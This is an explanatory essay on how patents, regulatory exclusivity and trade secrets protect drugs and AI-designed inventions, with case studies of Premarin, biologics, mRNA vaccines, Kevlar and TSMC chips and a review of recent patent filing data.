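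A company that makes a generic, a copy of an approved drug, can skip nearly all of this. It only has to show regulators that its product is equivalent to the original. Until 1984 in the United States and 1987 in the European Union, regulators treated the original company's test data, the most expensive part of a drug, as a trade secret, so a copier usually needed its own evidence. Lawmakers replaced this secrecy with a fixed period after which copiers may rely on the data, which spares patients from trials whose results doctors already know.

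Manufacturing secrets still make it harder for competitors to copy some vaccines and biological drugs, which companies make with living cells, but they give ordinary pills much less protection.

### Long trials and short patents

A company usually files for a patent when it finds the molecule, so the trials use up part of the patent's 20-year term. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, examined whether companies therefore avoid drugs that need long trials. They studied cancer because cancer trials usually have to show that patients live longer, which takes longest for patients who would have survived for years anyway.

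Two prostate cancer trials from 2011 show how much longer a trial can take when the cancer has not spread. The first, funded by a private company, tested a drug for cancer that had spread to other organs. It followed patients for a median of 12.8 months and took three years in all. The second, funded by the National Cancer Institute, a government agency, tested a treatment for cancer that had not spread. It followed patients for a median of 9.1 years and took 18 years.

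Budish and colleagues counted the trials in the institute's registry from 1973 to 2011 and matched them with survival records for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. Cancers that had spread to distant organs, which about 10 percent of patients survive for five years, had nearly 12,000 trials. Cancers that had not spread, which about 70 percent survive, had about 6,000. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across the 201 combinations, a 10-percentage-point higher survival rate was associated with 8.7 percent fewer trials.

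Comparing blood cancers (leukaemias and lymphomas) with other cancers helps separate the effect of trial length from other explanations, such as early cancers being harder to study or patients wanting new treatments for them less urgently. For blood cancers, the FDA accepts blood counts and similar measurements as evidence that a drug works, so a trial does not have to wait until patients die. The number of blood cancer trials did not fall as survival rose, and was about twice the number for other cancers with the same survival rate. The exception was cancers that kill quickly, where measuring blood counts saves little time and the two groups had similar numbers of trials. If blood cancers were just easier to study, they should have had more trials in that case too.

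Governments also prefer research that finishes sooner, so some of the pattern would exist without patents. But companies reacted more strongly. Where survival was 10 percentage points higher, the number of publicly funded trials fell by 8.6 percent and the number of private ones by a further 4.4 percent. Public bodies paid for essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor. The FDA had approved six drugs to prevent cancer, and every one relied either on publicly funded trials or on a shortcut measure such as blood counts.

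Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of these delays. The estimate relies on the strong assumption that shorter trials would have led to as much research and progress in other cancers as in blood cancers.

The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of companies' avoidance of long trials is due to patents. Managers who focus too much on the next few years would avoid an 18-year trial even if patents never expired. The registry also doesn't record who paid for about half the trials. The study provides strong evidence that companies avoid long projects, but weaker evidence that longer exclusivity would change their decisions.

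### Drugs that lost a patent during development

Gaessler and Wagner measured the effect of exclusivity more directly. For nine months after the European Patent Office grants a patent, anyone can file an opposition, and a panel of three examiners then decides whether the patent stands. Gaessler and Wagner followed 920 drugs that were still in development when a panel decided on one of their patents. Companies were testing many of these drugs against several diseases, so the researchers counted each drug-disease pair as a separate project, for a total of 2,788.

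Losing a patent shortens exclusivity more for some drugs than for others. European regulators keep generics off the market for ten years after approval, whether or not the drug has a patent. If the patent would have lasted 15 years after approval, the company therefore loses five years of exclusivity, but it loses none if the patent would have lasted only ten.

Of the projects whose patents all survived, 36.5 percent ended in approval, compared with 29.5 percent of those that lost at least one patent. This gap is weak evidence that losing a patent lowers the chance of approval, because a company will fight harder for the patent on a promising drug. Gaessler and Wagner therefore used only the differences in exclusivity that came from how the panels that rule on patents were staffed. The examiner who granted the patent sits on the panel in about two-thirds of cases, depending mainly on who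 else is available, and panels that include this examiner are about five percentage points less likely to revoke the patent. They estimated that each lost year of exclusivity lowered a project's chance of approval by 3.5 percentage points, from an average of 30.5 percent. In a later summary, they put the reduction at about 16 percent, which would be nearly five points.

Companies reacted quickly, with each lost year also making them 4.7 percentage points less likely to start the next stage of testing. When the panel decided early in development, before the company had spent most of the money, each lost year lowered the chance of approval by 4.6 percentage points. For later decisions, the effect on approval was smaller and could have been due to chance.

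A lost year of exclusivity meant a drop of 4.8 points for projects at companies with more than 30 drug projects but, unexpectedly, made no clear difference at smaller companies. By contrast, small companies seemed to suffer most after the Supreme Court weakened software and diagnostic patents. This is probably because Gaessler and Wagner studied drug projects that had already begun. A large company can move its staff to another drug, while a small one may have no other drug and so carries on. Investors might never have funded that small company if its drug had lacked a patent from the start.

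The main estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from almost zero to nearly seven points, and only 329 projects kept all their patents. The effect of losing patents everywhere is probably larger, for two reasons. These companies lost exclusivity only in Europe and could still hope for American patents, and competitors tend to oppose patents on valuable drugs, which companies are less willing to drop.

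The study found no clear effect on approval when a company lost no exclusivity from having a patent revoked. We should expect this if companies care about how long they can keep copies off the market and not about which law lets them do so. However, the estimate is too rough to rule out a large effect.

Doubt about AI inventorship takes effect more slowly than a revocation because it can last until a generic company challenges the patent, perhaps years after the drug is approved. Wagner and Wakeman, cited by Gaessler and Wagner, found that drugs reached the market more often and sooner once the patent office had decided whether they could be patented. Doubt alone may therefore delay a drug or keep it off the market.

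### Regulatory exclusivity needs no inventor

Regulatory exclusivity begins when a regulator approves a drug. Regulators assess a drug's safety and effectiveness, regardless of whether a chemist or a computer designed it. An AI-designed drug would therefore get this protection even without a valid patent.

In the United States, a new small-molecule drug gets five years of exclusivity, according to Durvasula and Ouellette's *Beyond the Pharmaceutical Patent Arms Race*. A drug for a rare disease gets seven years, and a biological drug gets 12. Testing a drug in children adds six months.

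In the European Union, generic companies currently cannot rely on the original company's data for eight years, and for two more years they can apply for approval but not sell. An important new use for the drug can add another year. On 25 November 2026 the European Parliament gave final approval to a reform that keeps the eight years but cuts the two years to one. Under the reform, companies can earn extra time, up to a total of 11 years, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* (2026). HSF Kramer's *Overview and Legislative Timeline* (2026) explains that the reform starts to apply 24 months after it enters into force, so no earlier than the end of 2028.

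European companies can also extend a drug patent by up to five years, as long as the patent and the extension together last no more than 15 years after approval. These rules determine how much a company loses in Europe if its patent fails:

| Years from patent filing to approval | Years of patent left at approval, with extension | Years lost under the present ten-year rule | Years lost under the new nine-year standard |
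|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 15 | 5 | 6 |
| 12 | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| 15 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 18 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

If companies could not patent AI-designed drugs, every new drug would get the same number of years of exclusivity, however long its trials took. Drugs that companies can develop quickly would lose the most, while drugs with very long trials would lose nothing. The bias that Budish and colleagues found would therefore shrink, but only because quick projects would become less attractive. A company that would not develop a drug to prevent cancer today would have no new reason to do so.

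The loss would be bigger in the United States. An extended American patent can protect a drug for up to 14 years after approval, and a small molecule without a patent gets five, so a company could lose nine years of protection. The estimate of 3.5 points a year can't be applied to all nine years, because the total would exceed the average chance of approval, but it suggests that many companies would find five years too short.

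Regulatory exclusivity also doesn't block every competitor. It stops a generic company from relying on the original data, but another company can usually run its own trials of the same molecule. Few would pay for those trials once the first company is selling the drug. The risk is more serious before approval. If a company publishes an unpatented molecule, a richer competitor can start testing it and may finish first. For a rare disease, the competitor's seven years of exclusivity could then keep the company that found the molecule off the market.

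A competitor can also test a slightly different molecule, which a well-written patent might have covered. And some countries offer little or no regulatory exclusivity.

A company without a patent would therefore have good reason to keep its molecule secret for as long as it could, perhaps publishing nothing about the structure until the trials were well under way. This secrecy ends with approval at the latest, but it could keep other researchers from learning about a promising molecule for several years.

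### Rentosertib

Insilico Medicine, which designs drugs with its own AI software, has taken one of them, rentosertib, into trials on patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Insilico used AI to identify a protein called TNIK as a promising target. Its researchers then directed the software to look for molecules that would bind to particular parts of that protein. The software generated structures and refined them for binding strength, novelty and apparent suitability as drugs. People made the molecules in a laboratory and tested them. Getting from the target to a drug candidate took about 18 months.

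The trials are taking longer. In mid-2025 Insilico published results from 71 patients in China who had taken rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the placebo group. The results are encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 patients, and larger trials have to confirm the effect before regulators can approve the drug.

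Insilico has to name people as the inventors on any patent for rentosertib. Whether a court would uphold those names in a lawsuit depends on what each claim covers, which can be the molecule, its use against a disease, or a way of making it.

The claim to the molecule is the most valuable, but it is also the easiest to attack because the software produced the structure. In a similar dispute between people, *MacMillan v. Moffett* (1970), an American court held that a chemist who had screened compounds and was the first to confirm that one of them worked was not its inventor, because someone else had already thought of the structure. If judges treat the software like that other person, testing rentosertib did not make Insilico's chemists its inventors.

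Insilico could respond that nobody had conceived rentosertib until one of its chemists recognised which structure worked, since conception has to take place in a human mind. In *Bergendahl v. Sasai* (2016), the patent office's appeal board decided that the researcher who identified the active structure among several was the inventor, because nobody had conceived it before. No court appears to have ruled on this argument in a case involving AI.

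The chemists may have a better claim to be inventors because they made the molecule. In *Falana v. Kent State University* (2012), a chemist had developed the method for producing a group of compounds, and the court treated this as a contribution to inventing the compounds. This helps Insilico only if its chemists worked out the method, and software can now propose such methods too.

Patent claims to a dose, a tablet or a treatment schedule are safer if people worked out those details during the trials. But such claims are also worth less, since a generic company may be able to use a different tablet or schedule.

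Esbriet, an older drug for the same disease, contains a molecule that chemists had known for decades when the FDA approved the drug in 2014. Durvasula and Ouellette count 20 patents on it, which nominally kept generics off the market for nearly 19 years, but the first generic arrived in 2022, eight years after approval. The seven years of exclusivity for rare-disease drugs would have covered most of that time without any patents. Rentosertib also has rare-disease status in the United States, so it could be protected for about as long even if all its patents failed.

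Esbriet is therefore some evidence that a company will bring a lung drug to market without a strong patent on the molecule. But regulators in Japan and Europe had approved the drug before the FDA did, so launching it in America was less risky than launching a new molecule would be.

### Filing without an inventor

In August 2026, lawyers at Sterne Kessler, an American patent law firm, proposed that Congress remove the doubt by letting the owner of an invention apply for a patent without naming any inventor. The patent statute would refer to an "inventive entity" instead of the "individual" who invents, and inventors would no longer have to swear an oath. A company could apply as the owner even if no employee had transferred the invention to it.

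The lawyers also considered a simpler change, in which Congress would forbid courts to cancel a patent because of AI's role, much as it has forbidden them to cancel one because the inventor concealed the best method. They rejected this because it would tempt people who had invented nothing to sign as inventors. They think their own proposal is compatible with the Constitution's reference to "Inventors", since the appeals courts that ruled against Stephen Thaler relied on the wording of the statutes and did not decide the constitutional question.

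If Congress does nothing, the lawyers at Sterne Kessler expect courts to strike down patents on AI-designed drugs, as the court did in *Fortress Iron* when the owner could not correct the list of inventors. They predict that drug companies would then keep more secrets and invest less. The firm has a financial interest in this argument, because patent lawyers earn more when more inventions can be patented. The argument may still be right, but the lawyers support their prediction about investment mainly by pointing out how expensive drugs are to develop, and they have no figures on investors turning away from AI-designed drugs.

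Gaessler and Wagner's results support that prediction better than the lawyers do. The prediction about secrecy is harder to defend for medicines. The lawyers concede that the FDA's disclosure rules limit what a drug company can hide. It could hide its databases, failed candidates and early research, but companies already keep much of this confidential. As for the drug itself, a company that lost the patent would more likely sell it with less protection or never develop it than keep it secret.

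One objection to the proposal is that the problem it solves is rare. The lawyers say that researchers commonly choose the target, the place where the drug should bind and the properties it should have. In one of their examples, an AI system generated nearly 30 million possible antibiotics, of which only 22 were made and tested. If people chose those 22 and had to work out how to make them, a court might well accept those people as inventors. This objection will weaken as AI does more of the choosing. The lawyers also describe a system from the Chinese company Tencent that designed an enzyme, tested it and improved it over repeated rounds, and it is hard to say what a person contributed there beyond the goal.

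Another reply is that longer regulatory exclusivity could do the same job. Durvasula and Ouellette want it to replace drug patents, for reasons unrelated to AI. On average, a company files its first patent on a drug 26 months before trials begin, when nobody knows what the drug is worth. Companies then keep adding patents, and generic companies challenge them. The average time before the first generic has stayed about the same for decades, so most of this effort seems to benefit only lawyers.

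Bills introduced in 2011 and 2013 would have given drugs for unmet medical needs 15 years of regulatory exclusivity if their makers gave up the right to enforce their patents against generics. The second bill had 95 cosponsors, split almost evenly between the two parties, but it did not pass. The law professor Scott Hemphill told Congress that a company would choose the 15 years only if it expected less from its patents, so the option would set a minimum period of exclusivity without capping it. He also thought the bill would reward many drugs that companies would have developed anyway.

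For AI-designed medicines, regulatory exclusivity still seems the better-targeted remedy. Owner filing would apply in every industry, including those where cheap AI inventions would appear even without patents, while regulatory exclusivity rewards only drugs that have passed their trials. Lawmakers can also direct it at the drugs they want most. The European reform includes a voucher for developers of certain new antibiotics, who can use it to extend the protection of another drug or sell it to a company that will. The Council of the EU (2025) limited the cost by barring the voucher's use on drugs with annual sales above €490 million.

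Longer exclusivity would keep prices high for longer, which is a reason to add only as many years as companies need. It also comes too late to help a start-up that has found a molecule but cannot afford to test it, because the start-up has to show the molecule to investors or a larger company long before any regulator approves it. A patent protects the molecule during those years, while regulatory exclusivity begins only at approval. If many AI-designed drugs come from such start-ups, owner filing would help them in a way that longer exclusivity could not.

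## Case studies of production methods kept secret

Unlike most pills, some products remain hard to copy after their patents expire because they are hard to make. Examples include the hormone drug Premarin, biological drugs, the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19, the fibre Kevlar and advanced computer chips.

### Premarin

The drug company Wyeth began selling Premarin, a treatment for menopausal symptoms, in the United States in 1942. The tablets contain a mixture of estrogens that Wyeth extracted from the urine of pregnant mares. Wyeth patented several extraction methods in the 1940s and 1950s, and the last of these patents expired in May 1975. But it never patented the Brandon Process, the method it used at its plant in Brandon, Manitoba. These facts come from a judge's findings, which Wyeth's law firm, Faegre & Benson, abridged and reprinted in *Protecting a Billion-Dollar Trade Secret* (2005).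 American sales grew from over $500 million in 1992 to over $2 billion in 2001, long after the last patent expired.

The Cancer Letter's *Premarin's 84-year hold on the market ends* credits trade secrets with helping the drug resist generic copies. The headline overstates how long Premarin held the market, because other companies sold generic versions until 1991. The official American drug standard of 1970 described the active ingredients as two estrogens, so a copy did not have to reproduce the whole mixture. In 1986 the FDA discovered that Premarin tablets release their hormones slowly, which meant the copies might not work in the same way. It withdrew approval of all the copies in 1991, according to its *Approvability of a Synthetic Generic Version of Premarin* (1997).

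A new generic had to contain the same active ingredients as Premarin, but nobody knew for certain what those were. The FDA had measured ten estrogens in the tablets and knew that they contained other steroids too. In November 1994 Wyeth petitioned the agency to reject any generic that lacked DHES, one of the ten, although it made up only about 4 percent of the labelled dose. Chemists had found DHES in Premarin in 1975, and regulators had treated it as an impurity. Wyeth's studies showed that the body turns DHES into a surprisingly large amount of what may be an active hormone.

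In May 1997 the FDA decided it could not approve synthetic copies until someone had worked out which ingredients mattered. Two applications had been waiting since 1994 and 1995, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Handling of Issues*. The FDA was willing to approve a copy made from mares' urine before then, as long as its detailed chemical composition was known.

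This decision made the Brandon Process much more valuable. A competitor that could once have mixed two chemicals now needed a supply of mares' urine and a way to extract the same mixture from it. It could instead apply for approval of a synthetic mixture as a new drug, as Duramed did with Cenestin, a product described in Relias Media's *Synthetic Conjugated Estrogens, A Tablets*. But the maker of a new drug has to persuade doctors to prescribe it, whereas pharmacists can usually replace a brand-name drug with its generic.

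### The suit against Natural Biologics

David Saveraid had spent most of his career in agricultural sales and had never worked in chemistry. In 1991 he began looking into making estrogens from mares' urine, and he founded Natural Biologics to do it. He studied Wyeth's expired patents and the Brandon plant's waste records, which listed the names and volumes of the chemicals it used. A university worked on a process from one of the expired patents but could not scale it up.

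On 31 October 1994 Saveraid telephoned Douglas Irvine, a former Wyeth chemist and one of the leading experts on the Brandon Process. By early 1996 he had called Irvine more than 50 times, for over 1,000 minutes in total. Fifteen weeks after the first call, Saveraid brought the University of Minnesota a typed procedure markedly different from anything he had considered before. By the end of March 1995 the university's pilot plant had been making the product for four weeks. The judge found the procedure essentially the same as Wyeth's.

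Saveraid made little progress in three years of working from the patents and the list of chemicals, but he had a working process less than four months after he first spoke to Irvine. An experienced chemist would have got further with the patents. Still, the judge found that nobody had legitimately reproduced the process in the decades it had been in use, so the patents evidently left out a good deal.

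Saveraid destroyed almost all his development records and blacked out the calls to Irvine in the telephone records he handed over, but he missed one page. After a trial in 2002, the judge permanently barred Natural Biologics from the business. The company appealed, arguing that a ban should last only as long as an honest competitor would need to develop the process. The appeals court upheld the permanent ban in January 2005 but noted that the company might later ask a court to end it (FindLaw's *Wyeth v. Natural Biologics, Inc* reproduces the ruling). Barr Laboratories, which had planned to make tablets from the company's material, then withdrew its application for a generic version of Premarin, as Pink Sheet's *Barr pulls application for generic Premarin* reported.

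Wyeth won even though its security had gaps. According to Natural Biologics, visitors had toured the plant without signing confidentiality agreements, unmarked documents lay on the factory floor, and two newsletters had named chemicals used in the process. The appeals court replied that the law does not require absolute secrecy.

No generic appeared for another 20 years. In December 2014 the FDA proposed a way to test whether a copy was the same as Premarin. Pfizer, which had bought Wyeth, called the proposal "fundamentally flawed" and wanted the agency to use a method Pfizer had developed, according to FDAnews' *Pfizer Calls On FDA to Replace Method for Assessing Conjugated Estrogen Products*. In November 2025 HHS, the American health department, announced the first approval of a generic in more than 30 years. Ingenus makes it, according to Chain Drug Review's *Ingenus launches first FDA-approved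 generic for Premarin tablets*.

Secrecy is only part of the reason Wyeth and Pfizer had no generic competition for 34 years. The secret process kept out copies made from urine, but it was the FDA's rules that blocked synthetic ones. Demand also fell sharply in the early 2000s, after a large study raised safety concerns, so competitors had less reason to develop a generic.

Wyeth gained most from the delay, and patients and insurers probably paid for it. A Wyeth executive testified that the company would lose 3,000 to 4,000 jobs and several hundred million dollars in marketing and research if a generic entered the market. But Natural Biologics expected a single generic to barely lower the price, so patients might not have saved much at first.

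### Biological drugs

Living cells produce biological drugs, such as antibodies against cancer or arthritis, and the choice of cells, nutrients, temperature and purification steps can all affect the final molecule. Competitors can buy and analyse the drug, but they have to develop their own cells and process to make a close copy, called a biosimilar. In 2009 the US Federal Trade Commission estimated that this would take eight to ten years and cost $100 million to $200 million, compared with $1 million to $5 million for a generic pill.

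The law professors Nicholson Price and Arti Rai argued in *Manufacturing Barriers to Biologics Competition and Innovation* (2016) that manufacturing hinders competition and innovation in biologic drugs mainly because companies keep their methods secret. This secrecy also prevents researchers from learning how changes in a process affect the drug. Regulators receive a detailed description of the process from the original maker but keep it confidential.

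The arthritis drug Humira suggests that patents can matter more than secrecy. The FDA approved Amgen's biosimilar in September 2016, so Amgen had developed a suitable process without the original maker's help. But a settlement over the original maker's patents kept the biosimilar off the US market until January 2023. Humira was one of the world's best-selling drugs, so it was worth spending a lot to copy. Price and Rai's argument is stronger for drugs with smaller sales, where the cost of working out a process may deter every competitor.

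Regulators are now making biosimilars cheaper to develop. In October 2025 the FDA proposed that many of them should no longer need a clinical trial comparing their effectiveness with the original's. It said these trials take one to three years and cost $24 million on average, and that laboratory analysis often detects differences better. If a biosimilar costs $150 million to develop, dropping the trial would save about a sixth of that. A competitor would still have to find a process that produces a matching molecule, so manufacturing secrets would account for a larger share of the remaining cost.

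### The mRNA vaccines

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine consists of tiny fat particles containing messenger RNA, which causes cells to make one of the virus's proteins. In October 2020 Moderna promised not to enforce its Covid-related patents during the pandemic. In March 2021 researchers at Stanford University published the vaccine's RNA sequence, which they had worked out from drops left in used vials. The patents and scientific articles also described the general method of making the vaccine, so the main remaining secret was how to carry it out reliably on a large scale.

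In 2021 the World Health Organization set up a centre in South Africa to develop an mRNA vaccine and teach manufacturers in poorer countries to make it. Moderna did not share its know-how, so the Cape Town company Afrigen worked from public information with help from university scientists. Afrigen had made a small laboratory batch modelled on Moderna's vaccine by February 2022, within months of starting.

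A vaccine for patients also requires a process that gives the same result in every batch, tests to prove that consistency, and clinical trials. WHO officials said at the time that help from Moderna could have shortened the work by a year or more. Demand for Covid vaccines collapsed before the centre had a product on the market, and the centre then turned to other diseases.

Companies that got help moved much faster. The Swiss manufacturer Lonza signed an agreement with Moderna in May 2020 and was making the vaccine's active ingredient before the end of the year. Comparing Lonza with companies that got no help exaggerates the value of the know-how, since Lonza also had experienced staff, suitable plants and plenty of money, and did not have to run its own clinical trials.

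Moderna sold almost $18 billion worth of its vaccine in 2021. People in poor countries waited longest for doses and had the most to gain from additional manufacturers. Moderna's promise not to sue over its patents did little for them that year, because no new manufacturer could use the patents without first learning how to make the vaccine.

### Kevlar

DuPont has sold Kevlar, a strong fibre used in body armour, since the 1970s. The original patents, which have long expired, revealed the basic chemistry, but DuPont kept many production details secret. Competitors could still make similar fibres. The Dutch company Akzo began selling one in the 1980s, and the South Korean company Kolon already had its own version, Heracron, when it hired Michael Mitchell as a consultant.

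Mitchell had worked on Kevlar at DuPont and kept confidential documents after leaving. He pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison in 2010. DuPont sued Kolon, and in September 2011 a federal jury in Virginia awarded DuPont $919.9 million for the theft of 149 trade secrets.

Hall and colleagues divide the award by the number of secrets to get an average of $6.3 million, though the correct figure is about $6.2 million. They call such calculations naive but take them as a sign that patents may not protect a company's most valuable inventions. They were writing in 2012. In April 2014 an appeals court threw out the verdict, and with it the award, because the trial judge had not let Kolon present evidence about an earlier lawsuit between DuPont and Akzo. Kolon wanted to show that DuPont had disclosed some of the supposed secrets in that lawsuit.

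The companies settled in 2015 instead of going through a second trial. Kolon pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal trade secrets and agreed to pay $275 million to DuPont and a criminal fine of $85 million. Naively dividing DuPont's $275 million by the number of secrets, as before, gives about $1.8 million per secret. Kolon avoided the 20-year production ban that the trial judge had ordered, and it still sells Heracron.

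DuPont's secrets never gave it the exclusivity that Wyeth had, because competitors found other ways to make a comparable fibre. But the secrets probably helped DuPont make Kevlar better or more cheaply than competitors could make their fibres, which can be worth a great deal even in a competitive market.

### Two-nanometre chips

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced computer chips for many other firms. Its 2-nanometre process involves hundreds of steps, and the machine settings at each step affect how many chips work. A competitor can cut open a finished chip and photograph its structure under a microscope, but the photographs do not show those settings. TSMC also owns thousands of patents.

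In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three engineers with stealing secrets about this process. One of them, Chen Li-ming, had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that makes chipmaking machines. Prosecutors said he asked former colleagues for confidential information so that Tokyo Electron could improve its etching machines and sell TSMC more of them. TSMC had noticed unusual access to its files. Prosecutors asked for prison sentences of 14, 9 and 7 years, and in December they charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary with failing to prevent the theft. Tokyo Electron had dismissed the employee involved and said it had found no sign that the information had reached third parties.

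Chipmakers replace their processes every few years, so this secret does not have to last as long as the Brandon Process did. It is most valuable when production begins and competitors are still struggling to make working chips. TSMC could have benefited from better etching machines, but equipment makers also sell to its competitors, so a machine tuned with TSMC's settings could expose some of TSMC's know-how to those competitors.

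### Know-how moves with people

Irvine and Mitchell had worked for the companies whose secrets they passed on, and so had Chen, according to prosecutors. Leaks through current or former employees are overrepresented in court cases, because nobody can sue a competitor for working out a process lawfully. The Premarin case shows why an experienced employee is so useful to a competitor. The competitor could ask Irvine about problems that came up, which it could not do with a patent.

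This is also why know-how is hard to license. A patent owner can grant a license by promising not to sue, as Moderna in effect did, but the owner of know-how has to teach it, which takes time from engineers who are needed elsewhere. The owner may also worry that the licensee will become a competitor once the contract ends.

AI could make know-how easier to transfer and to steal. If an AI system chooses the settings for a process and records every test, much of the knowledge is in files that a company can send to a partner, or a thief can copy, in minutes. Workers would still have to learn to handle the materials and equipment, but an outsider might need fewer conversations with somebody like Irvine.

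### Why famous secrets are misleading

People write about Premarin because its secret lasted so long. Suppose 1,000 companies each hide a process, and 5 percent of the remaining secrets leak every year. The average secret then lasts 20 years, but about 80 are still secret after 50 years. Anyone who studied only those 80 would conclude that secrecy usually lasts at least 50 years.

Failed secrets get much less attention. In January 2025, BioWorld reported that a judge had rejected Vanda Pharmaceuticals' claim that the FDA had disclosed its trade secrets to generic companies. The judge found that the information was not really secret and not necessarily Vanda's own. Companies have even less reason to publicise that competitors have worked out their process.

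The cases therefore help explain how secrecy works and fails, but a company cannot use them to predict how long its own secret will last. To estimate that, researchers would need a sample of secrets chosen when companies first decided to hide them, and companies have little reason to provide one.

### Proposals to share manufacturing methods

Price and Rai want to reward makers of biological drugs for disclosing the manufacturing details they have already given to regulators. To get a drug approved, a company has to describe the most important details of how it makes the drug, so competitors would learn more from these files than from a patent. Their proposal would be less useful for Kevlar or computer chips, because no regulator holds a comparable description of how companies make them.

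Governments could also require disclosure. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution. The government may have to compensate a company for disclosing information that it promised to keep confidential. But a company that submits information knowing that the government may publish it has a much weaker claim. A disclosure rule would therefore be easier to apply to future drugs than to existing ones.

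Compulsory licensing works less well for secrets than for patents. A government could order a company to hand over its documents, but it would have trouble making reluctant engineers teach well. In June 2022 members of the World Trade Organization made it easier for developing countries to authorise the use of patents on Covid vaccines, but the decision did not oblige companies to teach anyone how to make the vaccines. The pandemic agreement that WHO members adopted in May 2025 encourages companies to share technology on mutually agreed terms.

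The main objection to mandatory disclosure is that companies would invest less in better production methods. The earlier they had to disclose, the less they would invest. The process in the earlier calculation, which earns $1 million a year, is worth $10 million as a secret. If the company had to publish the process after 12 years, when American regulatory exclusivity for a biological drug ends, and earned nothing from it afterwards, the process would be worth $7 million. Processes that cost between $7 million and $10 million to develop would then no longer be worth developing. If the company had to publish after five years, the value would fall to $3.9 million.

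A single deadline for each drug would especially discourage improvements late in the drug's life. If a company found a better process ten years after approval, it could keep the improvement secret for only two years, and the process would be worth just $1.8 million. Lawmakers could avoid this by giving each improvement its own period of secrecy. But competitors would then receive only the older version of the process, and a company could keep its lead by making frequent small changes.

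## How firms protect AI-made inventions and code, and how well secrets hold

Companies kept the processes behind Premarin and Kevlar secret long before AI could invent. If doubts about AI inventorship are now pushing firms towards secrecy, patent applications should be falling, especially for production methods. One widely reported figure suggests that applications are falling, but it mostly reflects decisions firms made in 2023 and 2024.

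### Patent applications

The patent data company IFI CLAIMS reports in *U.S. Patent Applications Decrease Dramatically One Year After Reaching Record High* (2026) that American patent applications fell 9 percent in 2025, to their lowest level since 2019. The company asks whether research departments are relying more on trade secrets or the pandemic is still having an effect, but it offers no data on either. In *Patent Applications Drop 9.0 Percent in 2025*, the economist Baker, who dislikes patents, still calls the fall bad news for a country that uses them to finance much of its research.

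The director of the US patent office told Congress that it had received about 475,000 new applications in the fiscal year ending September 2025, 2 percent more than the year before (Squires, *Statement of John A. Squires*, 2026). International applications grew by 0.7 percent in 2025, according to WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty Yearly Review 2026* (2026).

IFI CLAIMS probably counted applications when they became public. Its total of 393,344 is far below the patent office's figure for new filings. It is much closer to the counts of published applications by Crouch, in *Pay to Cite*, and neighbouring posts on his patent law blog, which peak near 425,000 in 2024 and then fall. Since most applications stay confidential for 18 months, the different figures describe different periods:

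| Measure | Change | When firms mostly filed |
|---|---|---|
| US applications counted by IFI CLAIMS, 2025 | −9% | mid-2023 to mid-2024 |
| New US applications, fiscal 2025 | +2% | October 2024 to September 2025 |
| International applications, 2025 | +0.7% | 2025 |
| US patents granted, 2025 | less than −1% | 2022 and 2023 |
| US patents granted to American companies, 2025 | −5% | 2022 and 2023 |

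A company can also keep an invention secret by filing an application and withdrawing it before the 18 months are up. Withdrawals would reduce the number of published applications without reducing the number of new ones, but none of these figures show how common withdrawals are.

Another possible explanation is that the patent office raised its fees in January 2025, including those for some continuations, which are follow-on applications that claim more from an invention the company has already described. Crouch attributes a drop in continuations among the applications published in 2026 to the new fees. The fees may have lowered the 2025 total too, because the 18-month wait before publication runs from the original filing, so continuations often become public within months. Skipping a continuation doesn't keep an invention secret, because the original application already discloses it.

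The figures for 2026 show no retreat from patents so far. Based on the first 22 weeks of the year, Crouch projects that original applications by inventors in the United States will rise to about 18 percent of all published applications, up from 13 percent in 2022 to 2024. Part of the rise comes from the drop in continuations, and part from a small increase in original applications that he cannot explain. Nearly all of these original applications were filed in 2024. For more recent filings, Sterne Kessler's *Why IPR Slowdown Has Not Led to More Patent Litigation* (2026) describes "sustained strength" up to April 2026. The USPTO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Submission* (2026) gives a budget estimate of 2 percent growth in fiscal 2027.

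American companies may still be patenting less. IFI CLAIMS's *2025 U.S. Trends & Insights* says that part of the fall in their grants is deliberate, because firms use trade secrets for fast-moving technology, but it gives no figures for this. Its best example of a deliberate cut is IBM, which received more than 8,600 patents in 2021 and fewer than 2,200 in 2025. IBM chose to concentrate on a few fields, including AI, and its patenting was already falling when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

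Companies do patent AI itself. Patent offices worldwide granted 107,279 AI patents in 2025, 83 percent more than three years earlier, according to Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026). American applications on AI agents rose 40 percent in a year. But these patents cover AI technology, and people, rather than AI, may have invented all of it.

We lack data on how many inventions AI has helped to make and what firms did with them. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation*, found that American companies that hired more AI specialists in the 2010s grew faster and obtained more trademarks and product patents. AI seldom proposed inventions then, so inventorship was rarely in doubt. No published study appears to have compared companies that now use AI heavily in research with similar companies that do not, to test whether the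 heavy users patent fewer processes or mention trade secrets more often in their annual reports.

### Lawsuits over trade secrets

The economic consultancy Cornerstone Research reports in *Intellectual Property Litigation* (June 2026) that firms have "increasingly shifted toward trade secrets", especially for AI systems, software, data and chip manufacturing. Its evidence is the number of trade secret lawsuits in the United States, which grew by nearly 3 percent a year between 2009 and 2025, or about 60 percent in all. Growth sped up after 2016, when Congress let owners sue under federal law, and again after 2022. CRA, another consultancy, reports a much sharper recent rise in *Trade Secret Litigation Watch* (2026), with a record 1,552 new federal cases in 2025, 20 percent more than in 2024.

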